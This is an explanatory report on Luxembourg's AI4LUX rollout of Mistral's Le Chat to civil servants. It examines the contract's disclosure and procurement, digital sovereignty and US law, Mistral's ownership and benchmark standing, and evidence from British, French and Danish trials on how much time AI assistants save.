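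This is a fair defence of the country's overall position. It is less convincing for the disputed category, which Delles himself says measures whether a government has published quantifiable commitments. The price of the Mistral partnership would be such a commitment, but it has not been published.

The same three opposition deputies asked in June 2025 about red lines for AI and remedies against automated decisions. On red lines, the ministers referred to the uses that the EU's AI Act already prohibits and added none of their own. They were still assessing what measures to take on transparency and people's access to information, based on the work of a Council of Europe committee. The AI charter has since set rules on human checks.

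The data protection authority, the CNPD, is neutral in this debate. It already supervises compliance with the GDPR. Under a bill the government tabled in December 2024, it would also coordinate the authorities that enforce the AI Act, act as the single point of contact and watch over fundamental rights where AI is used. Anyone who disagreed with its decisions could challenge them before the administrative tribunal. Ministers can cite these powers as a safeguard, but the powers don't mean that the CNPD has approved Le Chat or any other AI4LUX project.

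### The meeting of 12 March 2026

Eight days after the launch, representatives of employees, civil servants and businesses met for a first three-way round table on AI. The government had announced that it would hold these talks with unions and employers to discuss how the digital transformation would affect them.

A week later Bauler and Graas (2026), deputies from the DP, the coalition partner of Frieden's CSV, praised the idea of involving staff representatives closely at an early stage. They asked whether the government had consulted the leaders of three bodies before it announced the talks: the Chamber of Civil Servants and Public Employees, which represents public staff in the legislative process; the CGFP, the main union confederation for state officials; and the FGFC, a union for municipal staff. They also asked what these bodies had said about the organisation of work, the skills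 required and the protection of staff, or, if the government had not consulted them, why not.

Interior minister Léon Gloden replied on 15 April, but he addressed only procedure and answered none of the three questions. Gloden (2026), in *Question parlementaire n° 3806*, said that the matter also fell within the prime minister's remit and asked the minister for relations with parliament to tell the deputies so.

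The concerns listed are the deputies' own. Neither document records what the CGFP, the other unions or the employers argued at the round table, so none of them should be counted as opponents of AI4LUX on this basis. The staff bodies could reasonably complain that they were consulted too late, unless ministers had also consulted them earlier. By 12 March the government had long since chosen Mistral and had promised the chatbot to all civil servants. Staff representatives could still influence the training, the rules and the pace, but hardly the choice of supplier or the decision to go ahead.

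The rollout went ahead in the meantime. Unions and employers also sit on the high committee that had the AI charter on its agenda in December, but officials had been using the tools for months by then.

Staff have reason to worry about jobs, partly because of what the supplier has said. Mensch told the French deputies that AI would bring growth but also destroy jobs, or at least change them, that some occupations were almost disappearing, and that unemployment might rise in certain fields. He called the situation "fairly explosive". Obertin says that AI is not there to replace officials. He was talking about one government's intentions and Mensch about the whole economy, so both may be right. But Obertin's assurance doesn't settle whether the State will fill officials' posts when they retire. A union would want to know that before it helped to automate the work.

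### The award, the price and the army

The government's announcement of the Mistral partnership does not mention a call for tenders, a competing bidder or a legal ground for not holding a tender. EU law normally requires a tender for a public contract worth millions. Exceptions include work that only one supplier can do for technical reasons, certain research services and some defence purchases.

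Luxembourg may have relied on one of these exceptions. The partnership may also be an umbrella agreement that doesn't oblige the State to buy anything, with purchases made under separate contracts. Mensch's testimony fits that reading, since he spoke of "framework contracts" with Luxembourg, in the plural. None of this points to a breach of the rules, and for now the fair complaint is about disclosure. The French economy ministry published the exact cap on its contribution to a small trial of Mistral's models, while the only public figure for Luxembourg's much larger deal comes from an article for personnel managers.

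Mensch's argument makes the award harder to judge, because he wants governments to direct their orders to European suppliers but also told the deputies that competition within Europe must stay very strong. Herblin-Stoop said that a European preference in public purchasing was still under discussion in Brussels, and called it an imperfect way to create openings for European companies. If Luxembourg chose Mistral without a competition, it applied such a preference before the EU had decided on one, and other European suppliers had no chance to show that they could offer something better or cheaper.

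Even less is public about the defence contract. It promises the armed forces "cutting-edge" AI tools, which could be for anything from translating manuals to selecting targets. In Paris, Mensch argued for such work, saying that AI is now at the heart of military operations centres and that an army that imports it could be refused access when it needs it most. He found it unthinkable that the French army's code should go through Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic and known for finding security flaws.

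Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, asked Mensch what ethical limits Mistral had set itself. Mensch replied that a company has no democratic legitimacy to tell an army what it may do with the technology. He said Mistral explains how reliable its tools are, and the army then decides on their use. He was speaking of the French ministry, though Mistral also works with France's allies. If the same applies in Luxembourg, parliament and the government will have to set the limits because the supplier won't. To do so, deputies would need to know what the contract is for.

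### Where the two sides part

Four of the disagreements are more about evidence than principle. The government believes that running Mistral's models in its own data centres makes the State more independent, while critics say the country still relies on foreign suppliers for much else. Obertin expects the tools to save officials time on routine work, but officials may spend some of it checking what the tools produce. Frieden has promised citizens easier access to the law through a chatbot, which is useful only if they can rely on its answers. Ministers also insist that an official, not the AI, will answer for decisions about citizens. But Mensch told the deputies that people tend to be a little lazy and think less as the machine does more for them, which is a reason to doubt how well this will work in practice.

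## Does running Mistral's models at home make the State independent?

Running Mistral's models in its own data centres gives Luxembourg strong control over its data and good protection against a sudden cut-off. It does much less to reduce the State's dependence on Mistral, and almost nothing to reduce its dependence on American chips.

Luxembourg's ministers group all of this under digital sovereignty, while French officials break it down further. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026) records how Stéphanie Schaer, who heads DINUM, explained the French approach to the inquiry that later heard Mensch. A French government circular of February 2026 defines sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously by controlling dependence on non-European companies at every level, from software to hardware. In practice, Schaer said, her directorate looks for immunity from foreign law and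 the ability to replace any component, including one whose supplier goes bankrupt.

For Luxembourg's chatbot, that leaves five things to check: where the data is stored, which country's law can force someone to hand it over, who can switch the service off, who can replace the supplier, and who makes the chips.

### Where the data lies and whose law applies

With web search off, requests to Le Chat and stored conversations stay on machines at the CTIE. Maintenance could be an exception, since some data may leave if Mistral's engineers can log in remotely or if the CTIE sends them a faulty conversation to examine. The government hasn't published what access the engineers have.

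Storing data in Luxembourg doesn't by itself protect it from foreign authorities. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft won on appeal because the court held that the law behind the warrant did not apply abroad. Before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress changed that law by passing the CLOUD Act of 23 March 2018. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the server is.

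Under the Act, American officials need a legal order to obtain files held abroad, and for the content of messages they generally need a judge's warrant in a criminal case. A provider can ask a court to cancel the order, but the Act's own ground for objecting applies only to countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that two Microsoft France executives, while trying to reassure French senators about data protection, had to concede that the company can't refuse an American order for data hosted in France.

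Encryption helps protect stored files if only the customer has the keys, because the provider can then hand over only scrambled text. It helps less with a chatbot, because the model has to work on readable text, which the company running the model can normally read too.

The deciding factor under the Act is therefore who controls the data. Unlike Microsoft, Mistral has no American parent company that a court could order to produce it. But Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral exports to the United States, and American courts can claim authority over foreign companies that do enough business there. The State's better protection is that only the CTIE holds the State's conversations, so Mistral couldn't produce them if a court ordered it to.

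By the same reasoning, American software can be fairly safe on a machine with no link to its maker, which is the idea behind Clarence's disconnected Google cloud. Choosing a European supplier matters most when the supplier keeps some access, for example for maintenance.

### Who can switch the service off

In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, as Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. A customer who uses a model over the internet can do little when that happens. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told the reporters that politics had already affected access to AI and that buyers should protect their supply chain, though he didn't mention Anthropic.

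Luxembourg's copy would keep running, because the model is a set of files on the CTIE's machines and doesn't need a connection to Paris to generate an answer. But some business software checks its licence with the maker's server and stops if it gets no reply, and neither Mistral nor the government has said publicly whether Le Chat does this. The State may also lose the right to use the software when the contract ends, even if the software still works. In a dispute, new versions and security fixes would probably stop first.

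The French government is now the one that could interfere most easily. Mensch told the inquiry that export controls apply to Mistral's defence work, because the technology has both civilian and military uses. The controls could affect the separate contract for Luxembourg's armed forces, but they probably matter little for the office tools, since most goods with civilian uses move freely within the EU. The risk is small because France is a close ally, but the State would still need French consent.

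### What an open-weight licence would let the State keep

How easily the State could replace Mistral depends a lot on the model's licence. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced a large model, Large 3, and three small ones under the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard licence lets anyone use, change and share the models, including commercially, as long as they keep the legal notices. It has no end date, and Mistral can't withdraw it from users who follow its terms.

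If the CTIE runs such a model and an American company buys Mistral, the new owner could close future models but couldn't take back the one the State has. If Mistral went bankrupt, the CTIE could keep using the model or pay another company to adapt it. If Mistral doubled its prices, the State could let the contract lapse and run the same model with different chat software, and Mistral would know this when setting its prices.

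The State wouldn't keep the whole product, though. Le Chat and the tools for building agents are separate software, for which on-site customers pay a licence fee. Without that licence, the CTIE would have to find or build a new chat window, document search and agent platform. Officials could probably copy their agents' instructions and documents into the new system, but instructions tuned to one product may work badly in another. The State would also get no further model updates from Mistral.

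The State would need money and skill to run Mistral Large 3 by itself. The model uses only 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters for each token, but the machine normally has to keep them all in memory. At one byte each, they take up 675 gigabytes, which requires a server with several expensive processors. The Luxembourg government's *Réponse de la Ministre de la Digitalisation* (2025) similarly says that open-source software in general is free in principle but takes considerable staff, equipment and money to use.

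Public sources don't confirm that Luxembourg's models are open-weight, and running them on site doesn't prove it. Mistral's Medium 3 was a closed model, but customers could install it on their own machines with four processors or more (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*).

Still, most of Mistral's current models are open. In late November 2026, *Mistral*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, marked every Mistral model on its list as open except a preview of Large 4. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* describes the finished version as open-weight, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported on 29 October that organisations can run it on their own servers. If the CTIE uses Mistral's current standard models, they are probably open-weight, but a version that Mistral adapted for the State could come with different terms.

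### Mistral's owners now include Luxembourg

Chatelain asked Mensch in May whether the Americans could buy Mistral. Mensch replied that the company turns buyers down, wants to stay independent and eventually wants to list on a stock exchange. American venture capital funds held less than 30% of the shares. Mensch said he would have been delighted to take European funds instead, but that there weren't any.

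ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, was Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. It invested 1.3 billion euros in September 2025 for about 11% of the company, according to Reuters' *Europe's most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025). Nvidia, the American chip designer, was also an investor.

In September 2026 Mistral raised another 3 billion euros, at a valuation of more than 21 billion. Samsung led the round, with the American investor PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). The new shareholders included the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the American firm Advent, and funds managed by BlackRock, which is also American. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, was already an investor.

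The American share after this round isn't public, but the size of the round puts a rough limit on it. Three billion out of 21 billion is about 14%. If Mistral issued new shares for all of that money, the funds Mensch counted would have dropped from just under 30% to just under 26% unless they bought more. Even if Americans had bought the entire round, which they didn't, the total would be below 40%. Mensch's figure may leave out industrial investors such as Nvidia, though, and voting rights don't always match shares. The French government could also stop a foreign buyer, because it can block takeovers in sensitive technologies.

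Luxembourg has no such power. Its 10 million euros bought less than 0.05% of the company and made up about 0.3% of the funding round, so Mistral would have raised almost as much without it. Tageblatt reported that the finance ministry announced the investment on Facebook as an active contribution to greater technological sovereignty.

The stake makes the State both a customer and a shareholder of Mistral. A customer wants low prices and the ability to switch suppliers easily, while a shareholder gains if customers pay more and stay. The stake is so small that this financial conflict is tiny. If Mistral overcharged the State by a million euros and kept all of it as profit, the State's share of that profit would be less than 500 euros.

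The political conflict is more serious. Ministers who have bought shares in a supplier will find it awkward to admit that its product disappoints, and competitors may doubt that those ministers would judge their offers fairly. According to Tageblatt, the 40 million euros for the partnership goes mainly on licences and support. When that money runs out, the State will have to decide whether to buy Mistral's products again. The decision would be easier to trust if the officials who made it had no role in the shareholding and published their criteria first.

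### The chips are still American

Mensch himself asked whether Europe can compete in AI without depending on suppliers from elsewhere, and answered "obviously no". Mistral raised 830 million dollars in 2026 for data centres with Nvidia processors, according to the title of European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* (2026). Landauro and Howcroft report that Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. Mistral therefore relies on one American company for hardware and will earn a good part of its income from another.

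The CTIE's processors very likely come from an American designer too, since American companies dominate the market for chips that can run large models. Owning the processors is still safer than renting them, because those already in Luxembourg would keep working if Washington stopped exports. The State would be affected only when it needed more capacity, spare parts or updates to the chips' software.

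That could happen within a few years. Mensch spread the cost of a data centre over five years, and he told the deputies that chips, memory and hard disks were all in short supply. Luxembourg is a small customer for these parts. Europe has some leverage because the most advanced chips can't be made without ASML's machines, but the Dutch government and the EU would have to use it, since Luxembourg can't do so alone.

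### What independence costs in performance

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an index of what models can do. The tests cover office tasks that take many steps, professional documents, programming, general knowledge and science. In the table, the Mistral results are from Artificial Analysis in late November 2026, and those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Mistral Small 4*. "Max", "high" and "low" refer to how much work the model does before it answers.

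| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 | 23.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 43 | $1.42 | 3.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 (high) | 26 | $2.06 | 15.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 | 4.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4 | $0.04 | 1.7 |

Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 44 in September, when Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *All Releases*. Those scores come from an older version of the index, so they can't be compared exactly with Mistral's 26, but Mistral is clearly well behind the best American and Chinese models.

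Large 4 is also not a cheaper substitute for the American model. On its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than Large 4 did on its high setting, for less money and in about a quarter of the time. These costs are for using the models over the internet, so they don't show what the CTIE pays when it runs Large 4 or any other model itself.

The gap is also wide in office work, which is more relevant to ministries than the physics problems in the index. GPT-6 Astra beat Small 4 by 57 to 12 in finance and accounting, 58 to 7 in strategy and operations, and 56 to 12 in legal work. Large 4 would presumably do better, since it is a much stronger model than Small 4.

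Officials would notice the difference most in long or difficult jobs, such as reconciling a budget across several spreadsheets or checking a draft bill against three existing laws. It also matters for programmers who use Mistral Code, and for the plan to build AI into procedures, where an early mistake can spoil later steps. A weaker model may be good enough for translating a letter or summarising a note. The State bought Le Chat largely for these simpler jobs, which the nine tests don't focus on.

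The model version the CTIE runs could matter more than the choice of supplier. Large 4 came out in October 2026, more than three months after Le Chat became available to state staff. Medium 3.5 scores 5, so officials may have had a far weaker tool in June than Mistral offers now. If the CTIE has the machines to run Large 4 and has installed it, officials have what Artificial Analysis called the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China.

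A state that hosts its own models doesn't have to limit itself to European ones. Mistral itself offers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z AI. Such a model could run on the CTIE's machines without sending anything to China. But Mensch warned the deputies that Europeans who import models also import their makers' choices and biases. In a ministry, these could affect how the model describes Taiwan or what code it writes, so the State would have to test for them.

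Luxembourg avoids some of the drawbacks of independence by allowing Copilot for work without personal or sensitive data. Officials who handle tax files or unpublished bills can't use Copilot for that work, even though they most need a capable model.

### France's way of buying an assistant

On 15 June 2026 Lecornu announced a further 655 million euros for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *France to spend €655m on AI*, reported that the main item was a single assistant for about a million public employees. It is meant to help with everyday administration, some court procedures and researchers' project applications. The money also covers an assistant for the health insurance website, computing capacity, research and support for businesses, so it isn't possible to work out a price per employee.

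According to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026), the French State began making several tools available to all its staff the next day. The State bars them from using ChatGPT and similar tools and requires a French model. Luxembourg is less strict, since Copilot remains available for harmless material.

France and Luxembourg differ mainly in who supplies what. In April, Schaer told the Assemblée nationale that DINUM was building a shared AI base for the ministries, with computing capacity from Outscale and Mistral as its AI partner. The new assistant presumably uses this base. Luxembourg owns the data centre but gets the model, the chat window and the programming assistant from Mistral. France rents its computing from a private company, but it divides the work between suppliers and keeps the shared base under the control of a state directorate.

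Luxembourg's arrangement is better for keeping data under the State's physical control. France's should make it easier to change supplier, if DINUM really can plug another model into its base. Schaer said France looks for cloud providers with a security label called SecNumCloud, which is meant to protect sensitive data from foreign law. Seven providers had it, so a ministry unhappy with one could move to another. France has fewer makers of large models to choose from, so its assistant may end up depending on Mistral as much as Luxembourg's does.

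DINUM has 250 staff and a budget of about 55 million euros, and its assistant is meant for more people than live in Luxembourg. The CTIE can't match that alone, but it could share the work. Luxembourg's state messaging service already uses the same open-source base as France's, Schaer said, and both countries are founding members of a European consortium that develops shared digital tools. A common chat interface that works with any open-weight model would be a sensible project for the consortium. Luxembourg could then stop relying on Le Chat while keeping its own data centre.

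### What would settle the matter

The government could answer many of the open questions by publishing a few pages of the contract. Those pages would need to show which model versions and licences it covers, what remote access Mistral has, and what the State may keep using when the contract ends. It would also help to know whether the contract limits price increases and whether the State can leave if someone buys Mistral. The government could publish all of this without revealing where its servers are or how it protects them.

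A practical test would be more convincing still. The CTIE could disconnect its tools from Mistral for a month and see whether anything stopped working. It could then run a few hundred typical requests and a dozen agents on another company's open-weight model, and have officials grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. It should also record how long the switch takes and how many people it needs. If a small team can switch in a few weeks, Mistral will have little power over the State when the contract comes up for renewal, but if it takes a year, the State will probably have to accept Mistral's price.

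## Do AI assistants save civil servants time?

AI assistants probably save civil servants a few minutes on suitable tasks, but the evidence comes from other countries. Luxembourg doesn't appear to have published any measurements of its own. AI4LUX states as fact that AI "reduces administrative workload and the risk of errors". Obertin and Houtsch gave no figures when they explained their aims to RTL Lëtzebuerg in June 2026, just after a test phase that could have produced some.

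### Three British trials of Copilot

The best-known estimate is 26 minutes a day, which adds up to 13 days over a working year. It comes from *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), a report by the British government's digital unit, the Government Digital Service. From 30 September to 31 December 2024, twelve public bodies gave 20,000 staff Copilot, the Microsoft assistant that Luxembourg's officials may also use for harmless material. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them answered a survey, estimating their daily saving by choosing a band from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts gave each answer the midpoint of its band, or 60 minutes for the top band, and averaged the results.

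Respondents reported saving the most time, 24 minutes, on drafting documents, and 9 minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. About 17% noticed no clear saving. Nobody timed the tasks, and only about a third of licence holders answered. Many of those who did were frequent users, with 39% using Copilot several times a day.

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports a closer study by one of the twelve bodies, the Department for Business and Trade. It covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 the department asked all the licence holders to keep a diary for a week, and it received 300 usable diaries, which recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. For each use, staff noted how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot.

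The analysts then counted time as lost if someone threw Copilot's output away or did the task only because they had Copilot, a correction that most surveys leave out. Copilot still saved a little time on most kinds of task, and saved the most on written work. Scheduling and generating images took longer than before. The department found no evidence that the savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without a licence hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had one.

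Microsoft's usage logs also cast doubt on the 26 minutes. The average user in this department took 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. The comparison is rough because the 26 minutes comes from survey respondents across all twelve bodies. But a single action is often a summary of one email chain, so either the respondents used Copilot far more than the average licence holder or they overestimated how much time it saved them.

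The department also watched eleven people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The method is sound, but eleven people across four kinds of task are too few for a reliable average.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the largest comparison group of the three. The trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 with 3,549 licences. Analysts compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues without a licence, and adjusted for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks.

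It isn't clear what the 19 minutes measures. The summary presents it as a daily saving, but the same analysis found savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, which already add up to 51. The figure therefore looks like an average per task, but then the eight tasks together would save about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

The department also acknowledged that licences went to whoever came first or had a manager's support, that there were no measurements from before the trial, and that all the savings were self-reported. Jobcentre staff and other frontline workers didn't take part, so the result may not hold for a Luxembourg office that handles applications all day.

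### France's trial of Mistral's models

The French trial is the closest to Luxembourg's case because it used Mistral's models. DINUM issued 10,000 licences for its assistant between December 2025 and June 2026, and Mistral AI gives the same figure for its French partnership. The French government's directorate for public transformation (DITP) evaluated the trial in *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), with researchers from several institutes and testers from the economic, finance and justice ministries.

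In the questionnaires, 66% of respondents said the assistant saved them time and 19% saw no effect. For a more objective test, about 30 volunteers wrote a reply to an email chain and a summary of a six-page document. Each did one task with the assistant and the other without, and two independent markers graded the texts out of 20.

| Task | Time without AI | Time with AI | Grade without AI | Grade with AI |
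|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email reply | 21 min | 19 min | 14.14 | 15.09 |
| Summary | 33 min | 28 min | 14.15 | 15.43 |

Before rounding, the savings were 2.5 and 5.4 minutes, or about 12% and 16%. The texts also got slightly better, so the volunteers didn't save time by writing worse texts. DITP warns that the sample is too small and the setting too artificial to apply the results to the whole civil service.

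The volunteers expected more from the assistant than these results might suggest. Of those who had written the summary unaided, 89% thought the assistant would have saved them time, and 73% thought so for the email. They may well have been right, but a survey that records only whether people think the assistant saves time doesn't measure how much it saves.

The questionnaires also overrepresent senior staff and probably satisfied users. About 86% of respondents belonged to the top category of the French civil service, and 35% managed other people. At the economic and finance ministries, 1,359 testers answered the first questionnaire, but only 465 answered the last. Half the respondents used the assistant at least once a week, and 57% said other AI tools met their needs better.

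France was already planning a national assistant in the month of the last questionnaire. Stanciuc reported Lecornu's plan on 16 June.

### What payroll records can detect

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2023 and in 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from eleven occupations where chatbots should be useful, including office clerks, lawyers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours changed for workers who took up chatbots and for those who didn't. They also used differences in how strongly employers encouraged chatbot use.

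Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly 14 minutes of an eight-hour day. Their pay and recorded hours didn't change measurably, and the data was precise enough to rule out average effects above about 1%. *KI in Luxemburg* (Adami, 2026) reported in June that AI had yet to show an economy-wide effect on productivity in Luxembourg, even though Fedil, the industry federation, was pleased that more companies were using it.

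The surveys, timed tasks and payroll records disagree partly because they measure different things. In a survey, officials estimate how long a memo would have taken without help, and those who like the tool are more likely to reply. A timed task measures the time directly, but the organisers choose the task and can't tell how often it comes up in a normal week. Payroll records cover everyone and don't depend on memory, but they show a saving only if someone is paid more or works less.

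In a ministry, finishing a summary in 28 minutes instead of 33 would rarely change an official's pay or hours, because officials are paid by grade for a 40-hour week. If Luxembourg repeated the Danish study on its civil servants, it would probably find no effect on either, even if Le Chat saved everyone half an hour a day. The Danish result is still a good reason to doubt that time savings automatically produce financial gains.

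### Where the saved minutes go

Checking an assistant's output uses up some of the time it saves. One user in the Department for Work and Pensions trial had to check whether Copilot's search results were relevant, and concluded that doing the job by hand would have been better. A French manager told DITP that the assistant generally saved no time because "je dois tout valider" (I have to validate everything). If a junior official drafts a letter ten minutes faster but the head of unit needs eight more minutes to check it, the office saves only two minutes, even though the junior will report saving ten.

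DITP calls such delayed drawbacks "debts" and lists thirteen of them. One is the extra work of supervising the AI's output. Another is "intensification", in which managers respond to faster work by expecting more of it. For example, a minister who knows that a briefing takes one hour instead of three may ask for three briefings.

In the pensions department, 89% of the users who saved time spent it on other work, and about 60% used it to improve their work or plan ahead. This can benefit the public, but it won't shorten a queue unless staff spend the time on the work people are waiting for.

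The largest recorded gains come from tools built for a single task. In April 2026 three French inspectorates reviewed AI across public administration. Their report, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), found that the legal directorate of the economic and finance ministries had halved the time it spent on documentary research. On Services publics +, a site where people comment on their dealings with the State, average response times fell from 19 days to 3 after officials began using AI to search documents.

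These are before-and-after figures, so they also include the effects of anything else that changed, such as extra staff or a new manager's deadline. Still, a fall from 19 days to 3 is large, and citizens notice it. The result supports Houtsch's plan to build AI into procedures. The inspectors also found that gains appear only after a period of learning and adjustment, so results from Le Chat's first months could understate its eventual benefit.

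### Results from older models

The British trials used Copilot as it was in late 2024 and early 2025, and the Danish surveys are older. AI models have improved greatly since then, so Copilot's failures at scheduling are a poor guide to what current tools can do. The French trial is more recent, but it ended four months before Mistral released the much stronger Large 4.

Better models should need less correction and handle longer jobs. Programming has changed most. Mensch told French deputies that Mistral's engineers now supervise agents that write code, rather than writing it in the traditional way. According to Paperjam, he put the gains for some users at five to twenty times. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but the French inspectors also list programming among the areas where gains are already confirmed. The CTIE's programmers may benefit from Mistral Code long before a typical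 ministry benefits much from Le Chat.

A better model speeds up drafting more than the rest of an official's job. In the French email test, the volunteers still had to read the chain of messages and decide how the ministry would reply. As drafting gets faster, reading, deciding and waiting for a signature take up a larger share of the total time.

### The 400 million euro projection

Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Luxembourg* (2025) estimates that generative AI could add 400 million euros a year, or 9%, to the value of public administration. This is a projection for when adoption is widespread, about ten years after it begins, not a measurement from Luxembourg offices. The consultants did the work in late 2024, before the State chose Mistral.

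The method comes from a 2023 paper by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs. It starts from an American database that breaks about 900 occupations into 41 kinds of work activity. The consultants assume that AI can automate 13 of these, up to a set level of difficulty, and work out how much of each occupation it could therefore do. They match the American occupations to European ones and apply the result to Luxembourg's roughly 31,000 public administration staff, using Belgian data where the local figures aren't detailed enough. They then assume that AI makes some staff more productive, and that those it replaces find slightly less productive jobs.

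So the result depends heavily on what the consultants think AI can do and on how similar a Luxembourg official's job is to an American one. It also doesn't subtract the cost of licences, machines and training. To produce 9% more with the same staff, the average employee would have to finish a day's current work about 40 minutes sooner and spend all of that time on equally valuable work. That is about one and a half times the 26 minutes in the British survey. The 40 minutes is an average across all staff, including the 21% whose jobs the consultants expect AI to affect little or not at all.

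Only about 85 million of the 400 million comes from low-risk internal work. The rest comes from tasks such as policy, case handling and rulings, which involve personal data or affect citizens and businesses more directly.

The report's disclaimer refers to Google as "The Company" and states that Google provided third-party data but doesn't endorse the estimates. The disclaimer doesn't state who paid for the report, but consultants normally use that wording for a client. The report also uses a survey done on Google's behalf, so it is reasonable to read it as work for Google. Its advice also suits a cloud company. In an example about a tax chatbot, the consultants estimate that buying enough machines for the busiest periods would take around 28 years to become cheaper than renting from a cloud. Luxembourg hosts its tools itself instead.

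Implement Consulting Group also says that an AI assistant on Guichet.lu, the State's portal for citizens, has "significantly shortened processing times". It gives no figures and cites only the portal itself, so this is hardly a measurement of time saved in Luxembourg.

### What the contract has to save

At the reported price of 8 million euros a year, Le Chat wouldn't need to save much time to cover its cost. The price works out to 160 euros a year per user if all 50,000 licences are in use, about 570 euros for each of the 14,000 people who had access in July, and about 11,400 euros per user with only the 700 initial users.

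Converting these sums into hours requires an hourly cost for officials' time. The consultants' figures give a rough upper limit. If 400 million euros is 9% of what public administration produces, the total is about 4.4 billion euros, or 143,000 for each of the 31,000 staff. Most of this is pay, because statisticians value public administration largely by what it costs to run, but it also includes wear on buildings and equipment. Assuming 1,700 working hours a year, it comes to 84 euros an hour. The table also shows the result at a more cautious 50 euros an hour, and spreads the hours over 220 working days.

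| Annual cost per user | Hours to save per year, at €84 / €50 | Minutes per working day, at €84 / €50 |
|---|---|---|
| €160 (50,000 users) | 1.9 / 3.2 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| €570 (14,000 users) | 6.8 / 11.4 | 1.9 / 3.1 |
| €11,400 (700 users) | 136 / 228 | 37 / 62 |
| €10,000 (Mensch's dedicated assistant) | 119 / 200 | 32 / 55 |

With 50,000 users, the time saved would cover the price if each user had Le Chat write one summary a week like those in the French test. With 14,000, each would need its help with about one email reply a day. If only half of those with access use Le Chat regularly, each regular user has to save twice as much time, but that is still only four to six minutes a day. The 700 users at launch could hardly have saved enough, but the first few weeks are too short a period to judge a five-year contract.

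The figure of 50,000 is optimistic, though. The entire public administration, including the municipalities, employs about 31,000 people, so the State could reach 50,000 only by including groups such as teachers.

The 8 million probably isn't the whole cost either. It may leave out the processors and electricity, the CTIE's own staff, and the work of connecting AI to each procedure. At 50 euros an hour, the State's seven-hour course on Mistral's tools takes up 350 euros of an official's time, more than two years of licence fees at the lowest price. Training all 14,000 users would cost 4.9 million euros in working time. According to Letier and colleagues, AI projects in French administrations often cost more than planned, and the French state's standard method for assessing their value leaves out indirect costs.

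Mensch's figure of 10,000 euros a year is for an agent that works for one employee all the time and uses about a kilowatt of processor power. Giving one to each of 14,000 officials would cost 140 million euros a year, more than seventeen times the reported price of the partnership. To cover that cost, each official would have to save between half an hour and an hour every working day. A programmer who supervises several agents might manage that easily, but someone who mainly meets citizens at a counter probably wouldn't. If Luxembourg moves from chatbots to agents of this kind, it will have to choose which officials get them.

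All these calculations value each saved minute at a minute's pay. The budget doesn't shrink when an official finishes a letter early, so the State saves money only if it leaves posts unfilled or avoids creating new ones. Otherwise, the return has to come as faster or better service.

### A trial Luxembourg could still run

It is too late to compare Le Chat's 14,000 users with a fair group of officials who have never had it. A fair comparison is still possible for AI built into the State's procedures, which the State hasn't introduced yet and from which it expects much of the benefit. The CTIE can't connect every office at once, so it could pick a procedure that many similar teams handle, choose at random which teams get the new tool first, and use the others as a comparison group until they get it six months later.

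The CTIE would record how many days each application takes from arrival to decision, how many files a team closes per working hour, and how often someone has to correct a decision or a citizen successfully contests it. It should collect the same figures for six months before the trial. Its logs would show how much each team used the tool, and asking staff a few questions a week at random times could show how much of their day they spend checking the tool's output. Publishing only team results would keep the trial from becoming surveillance of individual officials. The ministry should also publish the full cost, including training and the CTIE's own hours.

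With enough teams and several thousand files, such a trial should let the CTIE detect a saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of the working day. Ordinary differences between teams would hide a saving of two or three minutes, but a saving that small would barely cover the cost of the licences, and no citizen would notice it. The ministry would have to announce before the trial what result it would count as a failure, and then publish whatever it found.

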